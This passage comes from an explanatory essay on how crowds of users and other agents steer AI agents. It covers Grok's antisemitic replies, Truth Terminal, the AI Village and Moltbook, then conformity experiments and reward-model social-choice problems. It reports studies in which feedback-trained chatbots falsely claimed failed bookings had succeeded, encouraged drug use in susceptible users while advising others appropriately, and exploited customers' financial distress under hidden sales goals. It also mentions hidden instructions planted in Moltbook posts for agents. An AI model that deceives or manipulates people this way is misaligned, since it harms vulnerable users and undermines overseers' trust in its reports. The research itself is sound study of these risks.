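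These results support the first premise more firmly for an agent's behaviour than for its aims. Testing the premise requires a comparison between crowds, whereas Meta varied how much one crowd counted. Cursor may come close to making that comparison, because Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations by training it on the reactions of each organisation's own people. If engineers at a bank and engineers at a games studio each trained a copy of the same Composer for several months, a researcher could give both versions the same new task and see whether they still tried to achieve the same thing.

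## Steering through public conversation

Crowds can also influence an agent without training it, through its context and sometimes through money. Grok, Truth Terminal, the AI Village and Moltbook are four public examples. None of these cases exposed the same agent to two different crowds under otherwise equal conditions, so the crowd's effect has to be inferred. In all four, the operator had already determined much of what the crowd appeared to cause.

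### Grok in July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code behind the replies that its chatbot Grok posts on X. Over the next 16 hours, until xAI paused it, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Engadget, the update had brought back outdated instructions. xAI says it identified the responsible lines by experiment.

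According to xAI, three lines in Grok's instructions led it to put an engaging answer above its core values in some cases, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. One line described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". The last was to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

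On this account, X users supplied the tone and xAI supplied the instruction to copy it. The evidence for the instruction's role is reasonable, since the behaviour began after the lines came back and xAI says its experiments pointed to them. The evidence for the users' role is weaker, because xAI describes varying the instructions but not the posts Grok read. If Grok was only mirroring users, the same instructions should have made it friendly in friendly threads, and xAI doesn't mention checking this. Engadget also reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which mirroring doesn't explain well.

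The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* attributes more of Grok's behavior to its operator. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had presented Grok as a political counterweight to models like ChatGPT and wanted to train it on "politically incorrect facts". Records of Grok 4's reasoning showed it searching for Musk's posts on contested subjects such as immigration and abortion. Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Both explanations could be true, because a model that already leans one way may copy some posts more readily than others.

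xAI's revised instructions changed how Grok should treat the crowd. They tell it to assume that viewpoints from X users and the media are biased, and to look for sources representing all sides when a question is controversial. They still permit politically incorrect claims if the evidence supports them.

Grok's behaviour in July probably wasn't crowd steering. The influence xAI describes worked within a thread, so earlier posters would have shaped Grok's replies to people who joined late, but not its replies in other threads. Only the instruction to mirror posts, which xAI had added, lasted from one thread to the next. Some of the posters were also trying to provoke Grok.

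### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is an AI account that began posting on X in June 2024. Within four months it had a mission, a rich patron and a fortune in cryptocurrency. Most of the mission predated its followers, though it is easy to credit them with turning the agent into a prophet.

Its creator, the researcher Andy Ayrey, had set up two copies of Claude Opus to talk to each other endlessly. Some of their conversations treated an obscene internet meme, Goatse, as the basis of a religion. Ayrey then wrote a paper, with help from another copy of Claude, that used this religion as a case study. He fine-tuned an open Llama model with 70 billion weights on the paper and about 500 of the strangest conversations. In the interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* (Agnew), Ayrey estimates the training data at perhaps 500 megabytes.

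For its first few weeks the account posted jokes and general musings. On 5 July it announced that it would get its information from the message board 4chan instead of X, though it is unclear whether it could read 4chan at all. Three days later, a user asked it a question that contained the phrase "deep shitposts". About three hours after that, the account first mentioned the meme by name, and from then on it repeatedly said that its purpose was to spread the meme. The question may have triggered this, but it came from one person and could only bring out a subject that Ayrey's training data had made the model unusually likely to raise. A standard Llama model would have been very unlikely to start promoting the same religion in response to the same question.

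The account's patron was also a single person, the investor Marc Andreessen. On 8 July he started a public conversation with the account, asked what it would do with money and gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. The account had proposed making a film about its religion and launching a cryptocurrency, so the gift added resources to an existing mission. The bitcoin went to a wallet owned by Ayrey.

The token traders were a crowd in the full sense, though the agent's operator, Ayrey, also played a part. On 10 October, Truth Terminal posted about an invented species called Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, a user showed it a newly created cryptocurrency of that name. Ayrey asked the agent whether it endorsed the token, and 12 minutes later it said yes. The price rose so far that the agent's holding was soon worth more than a million dollars. The traders wanted a profit and had no plan for the agent,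 but they gave it something new to promote.

Ayrey also stands between the model and its audience. He told Agnew that he selects among the branches the model produces, picking out the salient parts and steering towards novelty. Followers could therefore steer the account indirectly if he came to prefer the kind of post they had enjoyed, much as Meta's users selected among versions of its chatbot. Ayrey says the model's humour has persuaded him to act on its behalf, so he was evidently not a neutral filter. Without a record of the branches he rejected, nobody can tell how far his choices followed the crowd's preferences.

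Followers, donors and traders clearly changed the agent's wealth, its reach and one of the things it promoted, but there is no good evidence that they changed its aims.

### The AI Village

In the AI Village, a project of the website AI Digest, several agents each get a computer and work towards a common goal while the public watches. In 2025 the organisers asked four agents to choose a charity and raise money for it. The agents ran for about two hours a day over 30 days, and viewers could talk to them in a shared chat. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

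Viewers diverted every agent at some point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made arcade games for them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet watched cat videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tutored someone in maths in Spanish. Other viewers asked for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw or suggested opening an OnlyFans page, and the organisers brought in chat moderation earlier than planned. Still, Tekofsky judges that the agents mostly stayed on task.

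Each of these requests was enough by itself to cause a diversion, and the agents then went back to work, so none of this is crowd steering. Viewers were also not the only distraction, as the agents spent so much of their time writing documents, progress trackers and reports nobody needed that the organisers had to urge them to do something else. Measuring the crowd's effect on their concentration requires subtracting the time they would have wasted anyway.

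The organisers repeated the fundraiser in 2026 with more capable models and a chat that only agents could use. This time the agents raised $510. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) gives several reasons for the drop other than the change in the crowd's influence. People watching the agents had been the main donors in 2025, so closing the chat shut out potential donors as well as distractions. An AI-run fundraiser was also no longer a novelty. The new agents had just spent a week on social sites for AI agents, and they then directed most of their promotion at other AIs, which were unlikely to donate. The models also had different talents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds of followers on Twitter, whereas GPT-5.4 barely reached ten.

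A more basic problem with the comparison is that the money raised measures how the public behaved, not what the agents pursued. An agent could work on fundraising every minute and raise nothing, or receive donations from viewers who enjoyed watching it play games all day. To isolate the crowd's effect, the organisers would have to keep the same models, open the chat on randomly chosen days and record how much time the agents spent on the task. Tekofsky does not claim to have done this and compares the project to anthropology in a real village.

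The 2026 run did produce one odd change that lasted. Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on the social sites were talking to themselves and repeating the same things, and it noted which threads to avoid. When it later compressed its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation", with a long list of forbidden threads. The change was harmless, and nobody intended it. The other agents' posts prompted the note, but Gemini's own summarising made it stranger than any post it had read.

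Sites like these can also make one contributor look like a crowd. On ClawPrint, a blogging platform with 37 writers, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, the best-known site of this kind, opened on 28 January 2026 and works like the forum site Reddit. Meta bought it in March. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.5 million posts and comments from 181,585 agents, collected by mid-June.

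Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers. Three parties can shape such an agent. Its owner writes files that describe its personality and rules. The site supplies a checklist, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent downloads it every 30 minutes and carries it out step by step. The third party is the crowd of other agents, which supplies the posts, replies and votes.

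Many posts on Moltbook contain language that could prompt other agents to act. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) searched 39,026 early posts for words and phrases such as "run", "must" and "how to", and found at least one in 7,173 posts (18.4%). The list also included "use" and "do", so the count covers instruction-like language in general, not just dangerous instructions. Replies to these posts were more likely to contain warnings than replies to other posts. Manik and Wang had no data on whether any agent did what a post suggested.

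Human influence on Moltbook was extensive and hard to see. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and reporters found that people could post directly as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people bypassed the site's checks to run large spam campaigns and to hide instructions for agents in posts.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person will prompt it at irregular times. For each of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take one, scores 0.25. By this measure, 15.3% of the agents looked autonomous (below 0.5), 54.8% looked human-influenced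 (above 1), and the rest were unclear.

Li also traced six phenomena that had made the news, including claims of consciousness, a religion and hostile manifestos. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts with signs of human involvement, the site's design encouraged one, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

Irregular timing is weak evidence of human influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-running agents kept irregular hours, although many acted less than a minute apart, which points to software rather than people. They counted comments as well as posts. Li excluded comments for this sort of reason, but a program can post in bursts too. Li checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours,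 compared with 36.9% overall. That suggests their owners were paying attention, but it doesn't show that they were choosing what the agents posted.

The 54.8% figure is a rough estimate, but it is enough to cast doubt on any account of Moltbook in which agents corrupt one another without human help, especially one based on the posts that became famous.

Researchers disagree about whether upvotes steer agents on Moltbook. If they do, their influence would be the closest public parallel to Riverwatch's notes on which posts did well.

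*MoltNet* supports the idea. It compared what 9,214 agents wrote before and after their most upvoted posts. In 71% of cases, the later posts were less like the agent's description of itself than the earlier ones. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the agents with the most upvotes tended to drift more.

But agents on Moltbook drifted with time anyway, so a change after a given moment may only reflect the passage of time. In *MoltNet*'s own data, similarity fell from 0.509 to 0.476 over agents' first week, measured without regard to votes. That fall is smaller, though it covers comments as well as posts and a different set of agents. A wave of token-trading posts also made up 57% of all posts in the data and nearly all of those on 9 February. An agent that joined this wave after its own most popular post would seem to have abandoned its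 persona because of the votes.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used a better comparison and found no effect. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of about ten and identified the best- and worst-received posts in each group. They then measured whether the next group moved towards the successful posts and away from the failures. They repeated the measurement with the scores randomly shuffled, which removes only the link between posts and votes and leaves an agent's ordinary drift in place. The real scores predicted the agents' later posts no better than the shuffled ones. Commenting on another agent's post didn't make an agent's later writing more like that post either.

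A minority of agents could have responded to votes even though the average response was zero, but the scores often gave them little to respond to. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 54% of posts received no upvotes and that votes were almost unrelated to what a post said. Votes probably did not steer most agents on Moltbook in its first weeks.

The checklist may explain this. Until a rewrite in early March, no step in it told agents to look at the response to their own posts, so most had no particular reason to learn from it. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old copies of the site's instruction files and compared the agents' behaviour before and after six changes. When new rules limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours, average first-day actions fell by 88%. After the March rewrite, which also told agents not to post just because it had been a while, daily posts fell by 48%.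 General advice to upvote good posts had little visible result during its weeks in a reference file, but after it became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. These are before-and-after comparisons on a site where much else was changing, and the last covers only four days. Still, the large effects followed changes to what agents had to do.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports the only controlled test on the live site, which ran 13 agents for a week and varied one element at a time. Changing only the personality file produced average contribution lengths from 9 to 261 words, compared with 92 for an agent with default settings. Changing only the model produced averages from 92 to 216. The test used one agent per setting and mostly measured style, so it can't establish whether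 the owner or the crowd has more influence. It does show how much an owner's choices can affect the way an agent writes before it reads any posts.

Wilson and colleagues did not let their agents edit their own personality files, because other agents with that permission had drifted and become hostile. An agent that could edit its file could write in what it had picked up from others in a passing conversation, which would make its effect permanent because the agent reads the file at the start of every session.

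Over a longer period, agents show signs of converging. Lai and colleagues followed 30,076 regularly active agents and found that each one's output became less varied over the weeks and slightly more like the others'. Li, Li and Zhou had seen no such narrowing in the first weeks. The agents may have influenced one another, but the change could also reflect models' tendency to repeat themselves and the checklist the agents shared. In interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53, the owners of the more varied agents tended to feed them unusual material and to step in when they became repetitive. Communities with more of these agents also had more varied posts from everyone else. The varied agents may have influenced the others, or they may gather in communities that are already livelier.

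### Experiments on conformity

Laboratory experiments can show the same model different crowds, which none of the public cases did. In May 2026, De Marzo and colleagues published tests of nine models, including GPT-5 mini, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. They put 50 copies of one model in a group and gave each copy one of two opposing opinions. At each step, their program picked a copy at random, showed it what all the others supported and prompted it to choose one of the two opinions to support. The copies had no memory and exchanged no arguments. The researchers used 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats versus dogs.

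The paper says that aligned agents can become collectively "misaligned", by which it means that a group settles on the opposite of the opinion it would have reached from an even split. Even a harmless preference, such as one for dogs, could count as misaligned in this sense. No agent did anything harmful. The experiments test whether a majority can outweigh a model's own leaning, which is a narrower question than whether well-behaved agents can adopt a harmful goal.

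The opinions a group starts with can often change the position it settles on. In one test, groups of 50 copies of the model Gemma 3 27B chose between classifying people by gender self-identification and by biological sex. Groups that began evenly split settled on self-identification, but when 45 of the copies began in favor of biological sex, almost every group settled on that. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model settled on renewables from every starting point.

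De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula fits nearly all the models and topics:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

P is the chance that a copy picks the default opinion, the one the model leans towards. The group's state, m, runs from −1 if everyone holds the opposite opinion to 1 if everyone holds the default. The strength of the model's lean is h, and β is how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The table works through two invented cases with β = 2.

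| | Weak lean (h = 0.1) | Stronger lean (h = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the default in an evenly split group | 60% | 77% |
| Chance when only 10% of the group hold it | 6% | 12% |
| Share of the group that ends up holding it, from a start of 10% | 3.5% | 99% |

When 10% of copies hold an opinion, only 6% pick it with the weak lean, so the minority shrinks and stays small. With the stronger lean, 12% pick it, so the minority grows slightly, which makes the next copy more likely to join, until nearly all copies hold the opinion. For this value of β, the tipping point is a lean of about 0.27. A modest difference in how firmly a model holds a view can therefore determine whether a hostile majority captures the group or dissolves.

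More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell on the vulnerable side of this line for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for the OpenAI model. The researchers also temporarily added "stubborn" agents that never changed their minds. When they added 35 to a group of 50 ordinary copies, the group switched sides on the gender question and did not switch back after the stubborn agents were removed. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For the most vulnerable pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to switch it. Someone who planted such agents would be deliberately manipulating the group, but a lopsided start can also arise by accident.

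*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 168,480 agents, drawn from 13 models, chose among 48 newly written songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents chose without knowing what others had chosen, while others saw how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents in their group. These counts started at zero and nobody planted an opinion, yet groups of the same model ended up with very different favourites. When the list also put popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who had judged alone did. This held for all 13 models.

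The groups of agents moved further from their independent judgement than people had in an earlier experiment with the same design. They moved about nine times as far when they saw only the counts, and four times as far when popular songs were also listed first. The comparison is loose because the people listened to music and the agents only read lyrics.

Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models followed the crowd less, with GPT-5 close to the human level when popular songs came first, but De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models followed it more. One possible reason is that De Marzo's agents had only other agents' opinions to judge by, and the commercial models ran with little or no reasoning. The agents in the song study had lyrics to judge, and a capable model can make more use of them. Developers have since released stronger models than any in either study.

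These results support the first premise for choices, provided that an operator shows the agent the crowd's opinions when it chooses. That condition probably explains much of the contrast with Moltbook, where votes were available but the agents' routine didn't use them. Grok did have a standing instruction to reflect whatever tone it found. Neither experiment changed the agents themselves. De Marzo's copies had no memory, so a copy moved from a captured group to an evenly split one would lean towards its default again. Only the record of other agents' choices persisted, and each new agent read it before choosing.

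## How harmless contributions add up to a harmful aim

Riverwatch's followers all slightly preferred worrying posts, but the second premise doesn't require a shared preference. Harmless contributions can also add up to a harmful result when people disagree, when they react before they know the consequences, or when the agent can treat some people differently from others.

### Votes on separate questions

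Suppose that a company asks the users of a shopping agent what it may do. The users fall into three groups of equal size.

| | Act without asking? | Spend money? | Spend money without asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | Yes | No | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
| In favour | Two thirds | Two thirds | One third |

If the company asks only the first two questions, each permission passes with two thirds of the vote. The company then builds an agent that spends money without asking, which Groups B and C, two thirds of its users, reject. Both groups' views make sense. Group B is happy for the agent to act alone as long as no money is involved, and Group C is happy for it to buy things after checking.

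List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this pattern the discursive dilemma and credit the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager with describing it earlier in courts. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two of three judges may find that the contract was valid, and a different two that the defendant broke it. Only one judge then finds the defendant liable, so the majority rejects liability even though majorities accept both conditions for it. List and Pettit proved that, under a few modest conditions, no voting procedure can guarantee a consistent set of collective judgments, even if every voter is consistent.

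In another of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each of the three reasons for doing so has majority support, but every worker rejects the sacrifice because each doubts a different reason. If the shopping agent's users also voted on whether it may contact strangers, they could approve each of the three permissions by a two-thirds majority even if no user would accept an agent with all three.

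Developers rarely put such questions to users directly, but a reward model can make the same mistake. Suppose it learns from examples in which the agent either acted without asking or spent money, but never did both. In each case, two thirds of users preferred that agent to one that did neither, which is odds of 2 to 1. A reward model that counts each behaviour as a separate advantage will multiply the odds to 4 to 1 for an agent that does both. It will therefore predict that 80% of users would prefer that agent, when only a third would. A reward model can learn that the combination is unpopular if users rate it, but ten yes-or-no permissions already allow 1,024 combinations.

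List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the paradox can't arise if, roughly, people can be lined up so that on every question, including the combined one, those who say yes stand on one side and those who say no on the other. Users who differed only in how much they trusted the agent could be lined up this way, but groups B and C can't, because they worry about different things.

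### What an average leaves out

A reward model usually doesn't know who gave a rating or how much the matter meant to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that when it is missing, standard training on comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule from the eighteenth century, the Borda count:

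Borda score of an answer = the average, over the other candidate answers, of the share of people who prefer it to that candidate

Training adjusts each answer's score until the answer's predicted average rate of winning comparisons equals its actual rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual rates. This holds exactly only with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer its own score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to generalise from them.

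Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by one point for 80% of students and raises it by fifty points for the other 20%. The average benefit then rises by 9.2 points, but only 20% of students prefer an answer that mentions the grant, so training removes the mention, even though the students who preferred other answers weren't trying to stop anyone from going to college.

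The Borda count also depends on which answers people compare. If 60% of Riverwatch's followers prefer a calm post to an alarming one, the calm post wins when those are the only two drafts. Suppose the agent then adds a clumsier copy of the alarming post, which everyone likes less than the original but the other 40% still prefer to the calm post. The calm post wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. The alarming post wins 40% against the calm one and 100% against its copy, an average of 70%, so it now ranks first even though no follower has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models readily produce near-copies of this kind. An agent that had begun to draft mostly alarming posts could therefore shift the count further towards alarm.

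Many developers first reduce the ratings of each pair to a single label, the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule instead, which scores each answer by how many head-to-head majority votes it wins. The calm post would win under that rule, but the Pell Grant would still lose.

The Borda count offers some protection because it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This makes it hard for a few enthusiasts to push a model towards something extreme. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But the Borda count gives little weight to any strong feelings, including those of someone who stands to lose a great deal.

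Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit training can lose in the worst case. They say a single reward model represents a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. If each person makes one comparison, and would choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, then for any training method there is some population for which it achieves no more than about 40% of the best possible average benefit. Standard training can do much worse when the developer keeps the new model close to the old one, as Meta did in its experiment with heart reactions.

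These bounds describe the least favourable populations, not how a typical crowd fares. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a later paper, co-written by Haghtalab, with a title that describes this kind of training as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

A developer can recover some of the lost information by estimating the spread of people's ratings as well as the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. A version that estimated the spread, and judged each answer by the low end of its range, did so for 13%. It was only slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness, at 66% compared with 68% for the standard model. The raters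 in this test disagreed because they had been given different instructions, so it is less clear how well the method would work when the raters themselves want different things.

### Approval now and benefit later

A crowd can agree completely and still mislead an agent if it gives feedback before seeing the results of the agent's advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to advise simulated shoppers. In one setting, a shopper wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn the features of three products only by asking the assistant. A larger language model played the shoppers and rated the assistant's service before learning whether the purchase was good. The researchers scored the real benefit as −1 if the shopper bought a product without the feature, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest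 suitable product.

As training went on, the ratings rose and the benefit fell below zero, so on average the shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, the trained assistant claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. The ratings accurately reflected how satisfied the shoppers were at that moment.

Liang and colleagues then showed the raters a simulated outcome of each purchase before asking for a rating. With this change, the benefit rose during training and ended above zero. The remedy suits purchases, because a buyer soon discovers what a television can do. It would be harder to apply to Riverwatch, because followers who stopped drinking safe water would have to learn that it had been safe, and the agent leaves out the repeat tests that could show this.

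Some evidence of the same gap comes from real users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common type of severe case, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

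Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Asking them for a rating a week later might have produced a different answer. A later rating would probably not have helped with users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, because most of them still held those beliefs.

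The higher approval rates are a correlation, and people may rate personal conversations, where most of the distortion occurred, more generously. Sharma and colleagues also mostly measured the potential for harm. They suggest that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to an assistant, in which case their approval would accurately reflect their preferences.

### When an agent can tell its users apart

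So far the agent has treated all users alike, which gives the majority some power to protect the rest. The majority loses that power if the agent can recognise different kinds of user. In this invented example, 98% of users slightly dislike manipulative answers, and 2% are very susceptible to them. The figures below are the share of answers each group approves.

| | The 98% | The 2% | All users |
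|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.558 |
| Manipulates only the 2% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.607 |

Manipulating everyone lowers average approval, so training on that average would discourage it. It would raise the average only if more than an eighth of users were susceptible. Manipulating only the susceptible 2% raises average approval by 0.007. This gain is small, but some gain is available however few users are susceptible, and the other 98% have no reason to complain because their answers haven't changed. A random sample of 50 users would include no susceptible users 36% of the time (0.98^50), so a reviewer could easily miss the change.

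The agent doesn't need to be very good at recognising susceptible users. It loses 0.05 in approval for every ordinary user it manipulates by mistake. If it finds all the susceptible users, it still gains more approval than it loses as long as it wrongly manipulates fewer than about one in seven of the others.

In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this strategy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training, and had language models play its users. In each round, the researchers collected the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on the chatbot's conversations with these users, then trained it to produce more of what had earned approval.

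Researchers first gave all the users exploitable habits, such as approving of responses that supported a bad impulse. Within a few rounds, a chatbot in the role of a therapist was encouraging drug use and violence. Another chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that kept failing, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings to a chatbot that admitted it.

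The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by their background information, which usually suggested that an exploitable user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the researchers removed this hint and marked the groups by other traits. They tested the 2% case only in the therapy setting.

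Williams and colleagues also tested whether a filter could solve the problem, which would count against the second premise. They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to discard harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the damage, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that the filter had accepted. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

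Adding standard safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up to three quarters of it. The added examples did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, which made a harmful model look safer. Even without them, those tests often missed the problem. For example, when 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

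Williams and colleagues wrote the exploitable users' reactions into the simulation, so the experiment shows what training does with such reactions but doesn't measure how many real people would react that way. The harm also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights, but those too are now small and old. The problem is probably less severe with paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

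Sharma and colleagues later found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 real conversations. That is well below 2%, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect faded as the exploitable group shrank.

In November 2026, Jiang, Li and colleagues tested whether models would exploit a weakness that a customer mentions (*The Customer Never Sees the Goal*). They gave 15 models a hidden sales goal that conflicted with the model's own advice, such as steering an airline customer to a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. They also varied one sentence in the customer's message, so that the customer said, for example, either that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue. Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money troubles to push the sale.

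In the nine open models, the sales goal raised the share of replies that exploited the customer's finances by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't. The figure was 6.7 points for anxious customers compared with calm ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol hardly pushed the hidden goal.

These models evidently had the abilities that targeting requires, but an operator gave them the goal in a written instruction. No published experiment has shown a current model learning to target vulnerable people from the reactions of a real crowd.

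### Training on an audience's choices

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, October 2025) is closer to the Riverwatch story because its models wrote for an audience that liked or ignored what it read. The researchers had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts from real source texts, with instructions to stay faithful to the facts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each chose between two versions of a text. The researchers trained the models on the version that most of the audience preferred and, in the variant shown here, also on the reasons the audience gave.

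For each task, they then used GPT-4o to check texts about 1,024 new items for several kinds of harmful content. "Disinformation" in this study means a figure that wasn't in the source text, such as 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave at least 78.

| Share of texts containing | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |
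| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.7% → 29.9% (+12%) | 23.0% → 25.0% (+8%) |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |

The underlying numbers are small, so the percentage increases can sound alarming. The 189% rise means about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts contained an invented figure, up from 17. The 40% rise in misrepresentation is from about 9 pitches to 13.

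El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misrepresentation again rose on average, but disinformation in speeches didn't change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The repeat also gives a rough idea of how much these rates vary by chance, because the audience can't affect a model that hasn't yet been trained on its choices. Before that training, Qwen's rate of disinformation in posts was 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Most of the changes in the table are no larger than these differences. The increase in populist language is more convincing because it appeared with both models, both audiences and both training methods.

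El and Zou checked part of the simulation with real people. Thirty-eight participants compared pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). So what the models learned from simulated shoppers also worked on people. Participants said only which description would make them more likely to buy, so we can't tell from this check whether people reward false claims. The researchers also labelled 100 texts by hand, 20 for each kind of harm. Their labels mostly matched GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o missed four of the ten texts they thought encouraged unsafe acts.

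At most, these results support the claim that repeatedly choosing the more appealing of two texts can make a model somewhat less careful with the truth. No simulated reader asked for an invented death toll. El and Zou acknowledge that real readers might resist more than simulated ones, since they can check facts and punish a source that gets them wrong.

### Whether large crowds cancel their errors

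Large crowds often judge better than their individual members because mistakes in different directions cancel out. If this were generally true of people's reactions to an agent, training on more reactions would improve the agent, and the second premise would describe a problem that only small crowds have.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this claim. An answer's value to one person can differ from its average value across people. If these differences vary in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next, standard training ranks the answers by their average value. Ordinary random error around a common view meets these conditions, so it does no lasting harm to the ranking.

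The Pell Grant example doesn't meet these conditions, because the answer that mentions the grant divides people far more than the others do. Manipulation doesn't meet them either, because a manipulative answer, unlike an honest one, changes the judgement of the person rating it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a related result by Shirali and colleagues, in which the gap between pooled training and a true average of individual choices depends on how widely preferences are spread.

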